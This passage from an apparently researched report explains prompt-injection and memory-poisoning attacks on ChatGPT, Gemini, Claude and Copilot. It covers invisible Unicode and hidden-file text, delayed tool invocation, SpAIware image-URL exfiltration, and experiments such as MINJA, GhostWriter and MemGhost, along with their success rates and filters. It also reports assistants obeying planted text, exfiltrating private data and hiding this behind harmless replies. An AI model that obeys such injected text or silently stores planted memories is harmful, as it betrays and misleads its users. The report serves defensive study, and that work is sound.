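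They reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement that June, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the attacks had worked on live accounts. It also said it had changed Gemini to ask for confirmation before more of its sensitive actions, handle web addresses more strictly, and use classifiers trained to recognise injected prompts.

Those changes did not end attacks through the calendar. In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed one that put the instructions in the description of an invitation. The Hacker News reports that the user only had to ask an innocent question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then summarised the user's meetings for a particular day, including private ones, and created a new event with the summary in its description, while giving the user a harmless answer.

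Miggo said the attacker could then read the new event in "many enterprise calendar configurations". Workplace calendars often let colleagues see each other's events. On a personal calendar, Gemini might still have written the summary, but the attacker would have needed another way to see it. Google had extended confirmations the year before, but creating an event evidently did not trigger one that would have alerted the user.

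Miggo attributes the success of its attack to wording. In SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, it describes the instructions as ones a user might plausibly give, harmful only because of what Gemini could do with them. The event titles in the 2025 attacks were much cruder, with orders in capital letters and fake markers suggesting that the list of events had ended. A classifier can learn to recognise such features, but a polite request to summarise Tuesday's meetings has none of them. This explanation fits the experiments by Ye and colleagues, in which injected commands worked best when the model processed them as the user's own text. Google confirmed the flaw and, according to Android Authority, added protections against this type of attack.

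### Text that people cannot see

The instructions in these invitations were ordinary text that a user could have read by opening the event. Attackers can also write text that software can read but users cannot see. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, includes *tag characters*, which most programs do not display. The security company FireTail tested whether assistants read them. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by vict0ni, describes an invitation whose title appears on screen as "Meeting", but Gemini also reads the invisible characters after it. In another example, a user asks for a summary of a harmless-looking message, and the summary promotes a scam website.

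Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable in FireTail's tests, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the characters, Cyber Security News reports. FireTail reported its findings to Google on 18 September 2025 and received a "no action" reply. Google considers the technique social engineering, a trick played on the user, and holds the user responsible for guarding against it, according to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*. That position is hard to defend because the user cannot see the characters and three competing products seem to filter them out. Google has itself warned Gmail users about instructions hidden in emails, invitations and files, according to Tenable's *Why Google’s Warning Highlights Critical Risk of AI Context-Injection Attacks*.

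Files offer many more hiding places. *PhantomLint* (2025) lists the main ones for PDFs and similar documents: text that matches the background colour, is too small to notice, lies beyond the edge of the page, or has zero opacity. White text is the most common, and many academic papers have contained instructions to language models written this way. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) explains that a PDF can also use an altered font, so that the reader sees different letters from the ones the software extracts.

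*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) tested a Word compliance report containing two false claims that a human reviewer would not see. One was a claim, in Word's hidden-text format, that the company had a security certification. The other was in the description attached to a drawing. Two common extraction programs, markitdown and python-docx, passed on the hidden certification claim as part of the report. They were working as designed, because hidden text is part of the file. The test used false facts, but an instruction could be passed on in the same way. Consumer assistants may use other extraction software, so the result does not establish which of them are exposed.

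An assistant could remove hidden text before the model reads it. The test system in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) has two optional filters that do this, one for invisible and off-screen parts of a web page and one for invisible Unicode characters. Removing tag characters from an email should rarely delete anything the user needs. Office files are more difficult, because ordinary documents contain hidden material for good reasons. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) searched 4,263 Word, Excel and PowerPoint files for features that can make the extracted text differ from what a reader sees, such as hidden columns and image descriptions, and found at least one in 17.5% of them. Rejecting every such file would block about one in six, and deleting every image description would remove information that blind users rely on. Neither of the test system's filters would have removed Tenable's blog comment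 or the instructions in Miggo's invitation, because both were in plain language and in places where people normally write.

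## How memory works and how injected text gets into it

An injected instruction can affect later chats if it causes the assistant to store a note, because the vendor's software adds that note to those chats. Security researchers call this *memory poisoning*. The note can contain a false fact or an instruction.

### Four ways to remember

"Memory" is text that the vendor stores in the user's account and later puts back into the context window. The model itself does not learn from the chat. The main products store and reinsert this text in four ways, which they often combine.

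ChatGPT's memory began as a list of short notes. Security researcher Johann Rehberger examined the feature soon after OpenAI introduced it. He writes in *ChatGPT*, on his blog Embrace The Red, that the system prompt listed a memory tool called `bio`. When he asked ChatGPT to remember that he liked cookies, the model called the tool, software saved the note, and "Memory updated" appeared with the reply.

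An assistant can also save notes without being asked, in which case the model chooses what to keep. Claude does this during a chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. For example, if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can save the new date and use it in the next conversation.

In the third design, a background process reads old chats and writes a summary about the user. OpenAI calls its process "dreaming" and has used it since April 2025, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Claude used to write such a summary every 24 hours, and some business customers still have that version.

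In the last design, the assistant searches past chats and retrieves passages from them, much as it would retrieve an email. It doesn't need to write new notes. In September 2025, Willison found that Claude had two tools for this, one that searched old conversations by content and one that fetched the most recent ones.

The table compares consumer accounts. It is based on Anthropic's page, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, and Microsoft's privacy page for the Copilot app it released in August 2026.

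| | Who can trigger a write | What the user sees | When the memory loads | How to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The user, by asking; ChatGPT, unprompted; a process that keeps updating a summary | A summary or a list in settings; "Sources" under some replies | Saved notes with every question, in Tenable's tests; past chats when they seem likely to help | Delete the note, the chat it came from and any other source |
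| Gemini | The user, in settings or by asking; recall of past chats needs no write | A list in settings; usually a label under replies that used it | When Gemini uses it for a reply; Google gives no exact rule | Delete the saved item; for recalled facts, delete the chats and disconnect the app that holds them |
| Claude | The user, by asking; Claude, unprompted | A list of topics in settings; searches of past chats appear in the conversation | Topics from the next conversation on; past chats when Claude searches them | Delete the topic; deleting the chat leaves it in place |
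| Copilot | Copilot, from conversations; in the previous app, also the user, by asking | A list in settings | In later chats; Microsoft gives no exact rule | Delete one note or all of them; switching memory off leaves them in place |

Most people who use these products have some form of memory turned on without having chosen it. Rehberger found ChatGPT's memory on by default in 2024, and Anthropic turns Claude's on by default for free and individual paid accounts. Microsoft turns on Copilot's personalisation by default wherever it is available. Gemini's use of past chats is also on by default, as Google announced in August 2025 (*Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*). Google extended the feature to free users outside Europe the following February, according to 9to5Google (2026). Connecting Gmail or Google Photos to Gemini's personalisation still requires the user's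 consent.

Deleting a suspicious chat often doesn't remove what the assistant saved from it. Claude's old summary dropped information from a chat once the user deleted the chat, but topics in the new version remain until the user deletes them separately. ChatGPT's saved notes also remain after the user deletes the chat. Claude won't save some kinds of information, such as financial account numbers, and saves health or political topics only if the user turns that on. These restrictions limit what a thief could find in Claude's memory, but they wouldn't block a planted note about which company to recommend.

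Someone who wants to summarise a page they don't trust needs a chat that cannot write to memory. ChatGPT's temporary chats never create or update memories, although they can use existing ones. If the user later saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and ChatGPT may draw on it. Claude's incognito chats also stay out of memory. Gemini lets users turn off personalisation for one chat, which stops it from using memory in that chat, but it can still use the chat to personalise later ones. Google directs users to temporary chats if they don't want a chat to affect later ones.

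### From a summarised page to a later chat

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an article about travel insurance. An attacker has added a sentence to the page that tells the assistant to remember that the user trusts a company called Acme. The write then happens in one reply:

1. Software fetches the page and adds its text to the context window, including the attacker's sentence.
2. The model treats the sentence as an instruction. It writes a call to the memory tool with a note such as "User prefers Acme for insurance".
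3. Software outside the model saves the note to the user's account. The call looks the same as it would if the user had asked for it.
4. The model writes an ordinary summary. Depending on the product, the user may also see a small notice that memory has changed.

A month later, the user opens a new chat and asks how to insure a trip to Japan. The software fills the model's context window with the vendor's instructions, the note and the question. The model recommends Acme and may add that this matches the user's preference.

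By this time the hostile page is gone, but a sentence about the user remains, written in the assistant's own words and placed in the part of the input where genuine preferences appear. The original instruction may have been in invisible text or phrased as an order, either of which a filter could have looked for, but the model rewrote it as a plain statement with neither feature. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's "preference adherence" rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. This is an improvement when the preferences are genuine, but the model will probably follow planted preferences more closely too.

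The note may also change what the assistant retrieves. ChatGPT can use remembered details to write its web searches, for example by adding a user's diet to a restaurant search. A planted preference for Acme could bring up more pages about Acme, which would appear to support the recommendation.

Finding out where a saved memory came from can be difficult. In 2024, Rehberger found that the date ChatGPT showed beside each memory was not the date it had saved that memory. ChatGPT's newer Sources feature can link a reply to a past chat, saved memory, file or email that influenced it. OpenAI's examples of these sources do not include a web page that ChatGPT was reading when it saved a memory.

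Changing the password does not help, because the attacker is not signed in to the account and the planted note is stored on the vendor's servers with the assistant's other memories. When the owner signs in again, the software loads the same notes. Signing out every device or replacing the computer leaves the note in place for the same reason. The note might also survive a switch to another assistant, since Claude has an experimental feature for importing memories from competing products, and a user could import the note with the rest.

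### ChatGPT's memory tool and SpAIware

Rehberger first tested three routes for writing to ChatGPT's memory. A Google Doc opened through a connected Google Drive account worked. ChatGPT followed all the instructions in it and saved each bullet point as a separate memory, then recalled those memories in a new chat. An uploaded image also worked.

The third route was a web page. ChatGPT fetched Rehberger's page but at first would not call the memory tool. He tried other wording to find out whether OpenAI's software had disabled the tool after browsing or the model was declining to use it. When the page asked for a picture and a memory together, ChatGPT saved the memory at least two or three times. An instruction to wait for a later message also worked occasionally. A software rule that disabled the tool after browsing would have stopped both versions, so the protection depended on a model recognising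 the attack. Rehberger suspected that OpenAI used a second model to check for instructions.

An injected instruction could also create dozens of false memories at once, or delete all the real ones. Rehberger reported the problem in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue", which meant it did not consider the memory write a security vulnerability, and did not fix the problem. Rehberger objected that letting an outsider change a user's stored data, and through it every later conversation, is a security flaw by any normal definition. His argument is stronger because the write lets someone without access to an account alter its contents, whatever causes the model to follow the instruction.

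OpenAI did respond when he combined the write with a leak. Rehberger calls this attack SpAIware and describes it in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. It worked like this on the ChatGPT app for Mac:

1. The user asks ChatGPT to look at a hostile website or document.
2. Instructions in it make ChatGPT save a memory. The memory directs ChatGPT to include an image in its replies, with the conversation's text in the image's web address.
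3. The app tries to display the image and so sends that address, with the text inside it, to the attacker's server. The image itself can be invisible.
4. In every new chat, ChatGPT loads the memory and the leak starts again.

Rehberger had reported the leak through images in April 2023, and OpenAI had added a partial defence that December, a service called `url_safe` that reports whether an address is safe to display. However, OpenAI relied on the *client*, the program on the user's side that displays the chat, to make the check before displaying an image. The website did this but the iPhone app did not, and Rehberger warned at the time that this design would cause trouble. The Android app and the Mac app, which OpenAI released in 2024, had the same weakness. If OpenAI's servers had inspected each reply before sending it, new apps would have had the protection from launch.

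Rehberger sent OpenAI a working demonstration in June 2024. Sometime in July, the text he was using stopped working, but he soon found another version that worked. In September, OpenAI closed the image leak with version 1.2024.247 of the Mac app, but this fixed only the last step. Rehberger states that websites and documents could still make ChatGPT save memories, and updating the app would not by itself have removed a note that was already in the account. He adds that `url_safe` still let some information through.

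### Waiting for the user's reply

Google had a defence against this kind of memory write. Gemini generally would not call sensitive tools while processing outside content, and Rehberger's tests suggested that the memory tool was one of them. He got around this with an instruction that took effect one message later, a technique he calls *delayed tool invocation*. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* traces the technique to his tests of Gemini's predecessor, Bard.

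In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein with an instruction at the beginning and asked Gemini for a summary. The instruction made Gemini end its summary with a condition and an offer to tell the user more about Einstein. The condition was that if the user typed "yes", "sure" or "no", Gemini should save several false facts, including that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. Any normal answer to the offer met this condition. When Rehberger replied "yes", Gemini saved the false facts, and in a later test it used them to answer a question about his age.

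The defence seems to have failed because it considered only what had prompted the current reply. During the summary, the source was clearly a document. One message later, the source was the user's "yes", and Gemini treated the memory write as something the user had asked for. The calendar attacks that made Gemini wait for the word "thanks" exploited the same weakness to open windows.

Rehberger reported the memory attack in December 2024, more than a year after he had reported the delay technique. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. Google had some grounds for this rating. The user had to keep chatting after the summary, the condition appeared in the visible text, and Gemini displayed a notice with a link to the saved facts. Still, many people will not read a long summary to the end, and a false fact in memory can mislead someone for months. The number of possible victims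 has probably grown since then. Only paying subscribers had the feature at the time, whereas Google's help page for saved information mentions no subscription.

Google told Rehberger that its product team might still fix the flaw, but he reports no fix. Techzine reports that Google also left the delay technique largely alone in an earlier case, when Rehberger used delayed invocation to steal data through links. Google restricted the links that Gemini could display and took no further action on the technique. In June 2025 Google announced that Gemini would ask for confirmation before more of its sensitive actions, but did not make clear whether saving a memory was one of them.

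Nassi and colleagues also list "Permanent Memory Poisoning" among their five classes of attack on Gemini, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025). This may not be independent confirmation, because one of their 14 scenarios relies on an earlier researcher's demonstration.

### Writes from a comment and from a forged request

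Also in December 2024, Tenable reported a way to write to ChatGPT's memory from the comment section of an ordinary website. A few months earlier, Rehberger had found that writing to memory through browsing was partly blocked. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes the technique, called conversation injection. SearchGPT's output carried the instruction to the main model, which saved the memory.

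Tenable calls the results *command memories*. An ordinary memory records something about the user, such as a job or a favourite food, while a command memory gives ChatGPT a standing instruction. In this case, the instruction could make ChatGPT reveal the user's other memories. ChatGPT had little way to separate the two kinds because users also save legitimate instructions, such as the tester's request for emojis in every reply.

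The advisory, TRA-2025-11, lists no fix for the memory write. Its timeline ends in March 2025 with the last of six requests for a status update. OpenAI later patched some of the flaws Tenable found in ChatGPT, but it is unclear whether this was one of them.

In October 2025, LayerX described a different route into memory, through the victim's browser. The attack is a cross-site request forgery like the one against the bank. When a user who is signed in to ChatGPT follows a link to a hostile page, a forged request plants hidden instructions in memory. LayerX withheld the technical details, so it is unclear whether the request wrote to memory directly or submitted a prompt that asked ChatGPT to do so. If it wrote directly, it bypassed the model, and only ordinary web security could have stopped it.

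The flaw affected ChatGPT users in any browser, although LayerX announced it as a flaw in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. LayerX considered Atlas riskier because it keeps users signed in to ChatGPT by default and blocked only 6 of 103 (about 6%) real phishing and other web attacks in LayerX's test. Chrome blocked 47% and Edge 53%. LayerX concludes that Atlas users are "up to 90% more vulnerable". Compared with Edge, that figure slightly overstates the drop in attacks blocked (89%) and understates the rise in attacks that reached the user (about 100%). Neither comparison measures how often the memory attack works.

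LayerX also claims that tainted memories can run malicious code. In its example, the user asks ChatGPT to write a program, and the planted memory makes ChatGPT add lines that fetch more code from the attacker's server. The user would still have to run the program. ChatGPT displayed a warning, but it was easy to miss in the surrounding text. In The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025), LayerX says that such attacks did not trigger "meaningful safeguards" in its tests, although its own report says ChatGPT blocks some attempts.

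LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI but does not say whether OpenAI fixed the memory write or any other step in the attack. Outsiders cannot easily check this without the technical details.

### The page summary that changed Copilot's memory

CoSnitch, the set of Copilot flaws that Varonis published in August 2026, included a way to write to memory without the auto-submit link. The user only had to ask Copilot to summarise a page. Varonis hid an instruction in the HTML of a page that displayed an ordinary article. In the published example, the instruction is a paragraph of tiny white text disguised as a configuration update. Copilot read the whole page, saved the attacker's text to memory and returned a normal summary.

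The attack didn't need a second message, so Copilot lacked even the limited protection that Rehberger had found in Gemini a year earlier. In one demonstration, Varonis used the planted memory to make Copilot describe a publicly listed software vulnerability as harmless. A user who asked Copilot whether to install a security update could then get a dangerous answer long after reading the page.

Varonis stresses that writing to memory creates no file, process or log entry on the victim's computer for security software to detect, and that the memory survives password changes, ended sessions and re-enrolled devices. It calls the injection permanent, meaning that the memory stays until the user deletes it. The Copilot app of that period made memories awkward to inspect. Microsoft told users to ask Copilot, "What do you know about me?", and Copilot would summarise its memory. Users therefore relied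 on a model that had already loaded the planted text to report it. An attacker could have added an instruction to leave that text out of such summaries, although Varonis does not report trying this.

Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis says the patches fix CoSnitch but doesn't explain which patch fixed which flaw. Of these cases, this one is the most likely to have included a fix to the memory write itself, but the details are unclear. Microsoft may have blocked the memory tool during page summaries, or it may only have set a filter to recognise Varonis's wording, which another attacker could change. An updated Copilot app released the same day lists saved memories in the settings, with a delete button beside each, so users no longer have to rely on Copilot to tell them what it has saved.

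### Why recall of past chats is harder to inspect

A user can read through a list of saved notes and delete the strange ones, but recall of past chats has no such list. If an assistant read a hostile page in March, that chat may contain the attacker's text, or the assistant's version of it, and the assistant can draw on the chat in June. It doesn't have to call a memory tool in between, so no "Memory updated" notice would appear.

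Other people's text can enter memory more directly. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT's memory can draw on connected accounts such as Gmail, where any stranger can send the user a message. OpenAI does not say on its help page whether it excludes text by outsiders when it updates the summary of what ChatGPT remembers.

The summary is also incomplete by design. OpenAI warns that it may omit details, including some from sources it does not display individually, and that the Sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped it. Injected text may therefore be present even if a user finds nothing suspicious in either place. Google's label for saved information is sometimes wrong, and Google promises only that Gemini "will try to" identify what it used from connected sources. Users can ask Gemini whether it drew on past chats, but the answer again comes from a model that may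 have read the attacker's text.

Claude's searches of old chats appear in the conversation as tool calls, and it links to the chats it cites, so users can check its use of memory more easily. Willison praised this in 2025 and contrasted it with ChatGPT's memory, which had no equivalent. Anthropic has since added topics that Claude saves without being asked. Users can read all of them in the settings, but Anthropic mentions a notice at the time of saving only for sensitive ones.

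Removing a recalled fact can take several steps. In ChatGPT, the option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source unchanged. To remove the information fully, users have to delete it from the summary, the saved memories, the relevant chats and files, and any connected app. Gemini users must both delete the chats and disconnect the app. Microsoft tells users to turn off the whole feature or contact their IT administrator if they want to delete what the work version of Copilot has inferred from past chats.

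With recall, a planted detail may fade or change because ChatGPT keeps revising what it takes from past chats, whereas a saved note stays until someone deletes it.

The attacks by Rehberger, Tenable and Varonis all ended in a stored note, so they are only indirect evidence about recall of past chats. Tenable's conversation injection comes closest to direct evidence, because it showed that ChatGPT would follow a hostile instruction SearchGPT had left in an earlier reply in the same chat. For the instruction to work in a later chat, a search would have to select that reply, or a summary would have to preserve the instruction in some form. Oasis Security's attacks on Claude searched past chats for private information to steal but planted nothing in them.

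## Experiments on how often planted memories take hold

The attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot show that outsiders can write to the memory of real products, but the people who found them rarely counted how often they failed. Academic researchers have, mostly in experiments on *agents*, programs that let a language model work through several steps and use tools such as an email account. Their main figures range from 0% to almost 100%, partly because they measure different parts of the attack.

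A planted memory changes a later chat only if three things happen:

- **Storage:** the assistant saves the attacker's text, or something with the same meaning.
- **Recall:** in a later chat, the software puts the saved text into the context window.
- **Effect:** the model changes its answer or action because of that text.

Suppose an assistant saves 90% of planted notes, recalls a saved note in 50% of relevant chats, and acts on a recalled note 60% of the time. The chance that an attempt affects a given relevant chat is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 27%. Any of these four percentages could truthfully be called the attack's success rate.

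Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the three steps separately in *Hidden in Memory*, but even they report two of them inconsistently. The abstract gives 60–89% as the share of recalled memories that led to the attacker's intended action, while the introduction gives the same range as the share of memories recalled. Their figure for the whole attack is easier to interpret. When a separate program managed the memory, the assistant behaved as the attacker wanted in 41.0–73.9% of conversational tests.

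### What access the attacker needs

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, attacked agents that keep one memory for all their users. Their method, MINJA, requires only an ordinary account. Against an agent that looks up medical records, it works like this:

1. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under patient B.
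2. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning and looks up B. It saves the question and the reasoning as an example for later.
3. The attacker asks more questions about A, shortening the added claim each time until nothing is left of it. The agent, copying its earlier examples, still looks up B.
4. Someone else asks about patient A. The agent retrieves the most similar examples from memory, follows their reasoning and returns B's data.

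The researchers tested agents for medical records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each of six set-ups, they tried nine pairs like A and B. Each pair had 10 or 15 attack questions, followed by 10 or 30 test questions. On average, the agents produced the attacker's reasoning for 98.2% of the attack questions and 76.8% of the test questions.

Consumer assistants keep a separate memory for each account, so a stranger cannot poison someone's memory by chatting from a different account. Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of shared memory, but that setting lets OpenAI use people's chats to train models. It does not load one user's memories into another user's context window.

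Email is a more realistic route. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes GhostWriter, an attack in which the attacker needs only the victim's email address. The attacker sends one email falsely announcing that a colleague has a new address. The agent saves that address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. The researchers tried 16 such scenarios, five times each, on every combination of five memory systems and four models.

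The MemGhost attack, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), also begins with a single email. The researchers trained a small language model to write the emails by testing drafts on their own imitation of a personal agent. They then attacked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and an agent they had built with Anthropic's Claude Code software. The attacker had only one attempt and could not see how the victim's agent reacted.

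### How often agents save the text

GhostWriter's storage rate was about 98%, mostly because the agents automatically turned every incoming email into a memory. Only the two systems that rewrite text before saving it lost the attacker's message in some cases. The rate could be much lower for an assistant that selects what to save.

The agents in the MemGhost tests did have to decide. The table gives the results for 56 planted memories. A "background" check runs on a schedule, while a "foreground" check follows a user's request.

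| Agent and model | Type of check | Saved | Saved, hidden from the user and effective later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | Background | 96.4% | 87.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | Foreground | 94.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Code agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Background | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| Claude Code agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Foreground | 51.8% | 48.2% |

The researchers also tried five handwritten attacks, built around a plain request to save the memory silently. None of them got either model to save anything. A test that used only these attacks would have made both models look safe.

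Sonnet 4.6 also blocked most attempts when Pulipaka and colleagues hid instructions in documents. It saved only 15 of 200 memories (7.5%) designed to influence an agent's actions, while GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of planted memories. The two studies used different memories and different software, so the attack's wording may not explain the whole gap between 7.5% and 73.2% for the same model. Still, a model's storage rate is hard to interpret without a description of the attack.

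### Competition from genuine memories

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated MINJA on a health-record agent and argued that the original conditions were idealised. With an empty memory, the attack worked 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama 3.1 8B. When they added six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0%, respectively.

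The criticism is only partly fair. Dong and colleagues had also mixed ordinary questions into the agent's memory, usually 50 for the medical agent, but none concerned the targeted patient. They used 15 attack questions per pair, whereas Sunil and colleagues used two. The agent in the newer study retrieved three records at a time, so two genuine records about the right patient could fill most of the places.

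Dong and colleagues found some of this effect when they raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100. The attack's success rate on one medical database fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it barely changed on the shopping agent. They suggest that the questions in that medical database were short and so alike that the planted records no longer stood out.

The health-record study is small, covering one pair of patients and 50 versions of the attack. Some of its percentages don't match 50 trials. For example, 6.67% is one in 15. The agent searched its memory by counting the character changes needed to turn one text into another, which is much cruder than the embedding search many assistants use. The study's "injection success rate" seems to measure recall for GPT-4o-mini and storage for Llama, so only the figures for the final answer are easy to compare between the two models.

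Two other experiments support the main finding. *MemoryDojo* (2026) filled several memory systems with long, harmless chat histories before testing later tasks. It reports 97.58% injection success but only 8.06% attack success for one system, A-MEM. Torres and colleagues sent their agents a standard prompt injection that did not resemble anything the user would later ask. The agents saved it about as often as they saved GhostWriter's emails, but it affected at most 16.7% of later requests because the agents seldom recalled it.

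GhostWriter's own emails avoided this problem because the attacker rewrites each one until it closely resembles the kind of request that should trigger it. With two of the four models, the agents recalled the planted memory about 94% of the time, even though their memories also held a simulated week of legitimate emails and meetings.

An agent that retrieves more records is more likely to retrieve a planted one. When Sunil and colleagues let the agent retrieve ten records instead of three, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from 6% to 38%. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found more generally that agents which save and retrieve more do better on long tasks but are easier to poison.

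### From recall to a changed answer

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what happens after a planted memory is stored. In one example, an imported note contains an instruction to name the wrong company as the recipient of an expense payment. The researchers remove the note and start a new session, in which the user asks for a routine expense summary. The agent produces a complete summary that includes the attacker's company.

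Saved rules like this one redirected 59.38–76.39% of later tasks across four combinations of agent and model. In an average of 55.71% of cases, the agent also finished the task and did nothing else that looked abnormal. To get the rules into memory, the researchers had the user ask the agent to adopt a working convention, and they could repeat the attempt once. This method is reasonable for studying the later effect, but the figures don't measure how often an unsuspecting user's assistant would save such a rule.

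The later-effect figures in these studies look comparable but count different cases:

| Study | Reported later effect | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 76.8% | All test questions, whether or not each attack question had worked |
| GhostWriter | About 60% | One later request per run; unclear whether runs without recall count |
| MemGhost on GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | All cases, using memories already known to work |
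| MemHarmBench | 59.38–76.39% | Only cases in which the agent had saved the rule |

The MemGhost figure of 87.5% needs the largest correction. Zhang and colleagues inserted each of 200 planted memories directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, kept only the 108 that changed its behaviour, and drew their 56 test cases from those. If the discarded memories had been included, and had been just as easy to save but never affected a later chat, the figure would have been about 47%. That could be too low, because some of the discarded memories may have failed only because the test question was poor.

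### The chance of an effect over many chats

Most of these experiments try a planted memory in only one later session, but a real one can wait through many chats. Let *w* be the chance that the assistant saves the note. Let *a* be the chance that a saved note affects any one later chat on a relevant subject, so *a* combines recall and effect. If each chat is independent of the others, a saved note leaves all *n* chats unaffected with probability (1 − a)^n. The chance of at least one effect is therefore:

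`P = w(1 − (1 − a)^n)`

The table compares two invented assistants, one that saves planted notes easily but seldom acts on them, and another that seldom saves them but usually acts on those it does save.

| Relevant chats | w = 0.5, a = 0.1 | w = 0.1, a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | 33% | 10% |
| 30 | 48% | 10% |

After one chat, the assistants are almost equally likely to have given an affected answer, but after thirty, the one that saves notes easily is nearly five times as likely to have done so. An experiment that measures only the success of the whole attack in one later chat could not distinguish them. The chance of an affected answer also never exceeds *w*, however many chats follow, so preventing storage limits the harm permanently, while making the model less likely to act on a note may only delay it.

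GhostWriter's 98% and 60% do not fit this formula well. The paper describes activation "after retrieval" but also presents 60% as the average across all agents, so it is unclear whether the figure already includes recall failures. Each run included only one later request, which the researchers chose to match the planted memory. A user's real chats would match it less closely.

The formula's weakest assumption is that a saved note's effect in one chat is independent of its effect in others. Suppose one saved note in ten affects every relevant chat and the other nine affect none. The average value of *a* is still 0.1, but with *w* at 0.5, the chance of an effect stays at 5% after thirty chats instead of rising to 48%. Real notes probably fall between these extremes. GhostWriter's results varied with the attacker's goal, so some notes are evidently stronger than others. When they are, the formula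 overestimates the risk. It also ignores that the user may delete the note or the assistant may revise it. Zhang and colleagues did not test how planted memories change over weeks of use.

### Filters that decide what to save

Torres and colleagues also built a defence, AM-Sentry, which checks memories before the agent saves them and can check them again on recall. It has three levels of strictness. The lowest only asks a language model whether a memory would be useful. At the middle level, the model gives scores from 0 to 1 for how far the source can be identified and trusted (*o*), how reliable the information is (*r*), what type of text it is (*t*) and how useful it would be (*u*). Ordinary software then calculates:

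`usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r`

`vulnerability = t(1 − o)`

The agent saves a memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has a *t* of 1 and an untrusted email has an *o* of 0.2, so an instruction in such an email scores 0.8 for vulnerability and is rejected. Contact information has a *t* of only 0.1, so a stranger's false notice of a colleague's new address would score 0.08. If the model considered the notice essential, the filter would accept it even with a reliability of zero, so GhostWriter's standard example could get through. In the tests, agents using GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash still saved at least 70% of planted memories at the middle level.

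The strictest level uses a seven-item checklist that directly covers whether a memory could change the agent's behaviour. A second model then checks for signs that the email has manipulated the first. This cut storage to an average of 15% on three models, but Llama 3.1 8B still stored 77%. With the check on recall added, the whole attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on the three stronger models and 20% on Llama. The agents remained almost as useful. The researchers tested only attackers who did not know about the filter, and they chose the weights in its formulas by intuition.

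Sunil and colleagues had less success with a filter that gives each memory a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 memories it examined. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, and 54 of those 82 were malicious. Every accepted memory had the highest possible score. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) argues that almost all of this research reports attack success without reporting how much a defence reduces the assistant's usefulness when nobody is attacking. A filter that rejects everything, as this one did with GPT-4o-mini, stops every attack but also leaves the assistant with no memory.

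Polite wording also makes prompt injection harder for filters to detect. When Torres and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini to look for prompt injection in their emails, it recognised 85% of those that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made courteous requests.

### How far the results apply to consumer assistants

None of these studies tested a live consumer product. Pulipaka and colleagues came closest by imitating how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini present documents and memory tools to the model, but they could not reproduce any hidden checks that run on the vendors' servers.

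Storage rates are therefore the hardest results to apply to consumer assistants. GhostWriter's 98% comes from agents that save every email, and no major consumer assistant is known to do that with its list of saved notes. Vendors may also block the memory tool after the assistant has read outside text, as Google tried to do, or run a filter they have never described. These protections could put the real rate far below the research figures. The demonstrations on commercial products show that the rate was above zero for the versions tested, but they are not enough to estimate it.

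An attacker may find it easier to get a planted memory recalled in some consumer products than in the experiments. In Tenable's tests, ChatGPT added its saved notes to every question, so a planted note did not have to be selected over genuine ones. The low success rates in the health-record study would not apply to this design, but they are more relevant to assistants that search past chats and retrieve only a few passages.

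The results on how a recalled memory affects the model's behavior probably apply best to consumer assistants, because this effect depends heavily on the model and some of the experiments used models from the same families. But a vendor can change the effect by giving the model different instructions about using memories.

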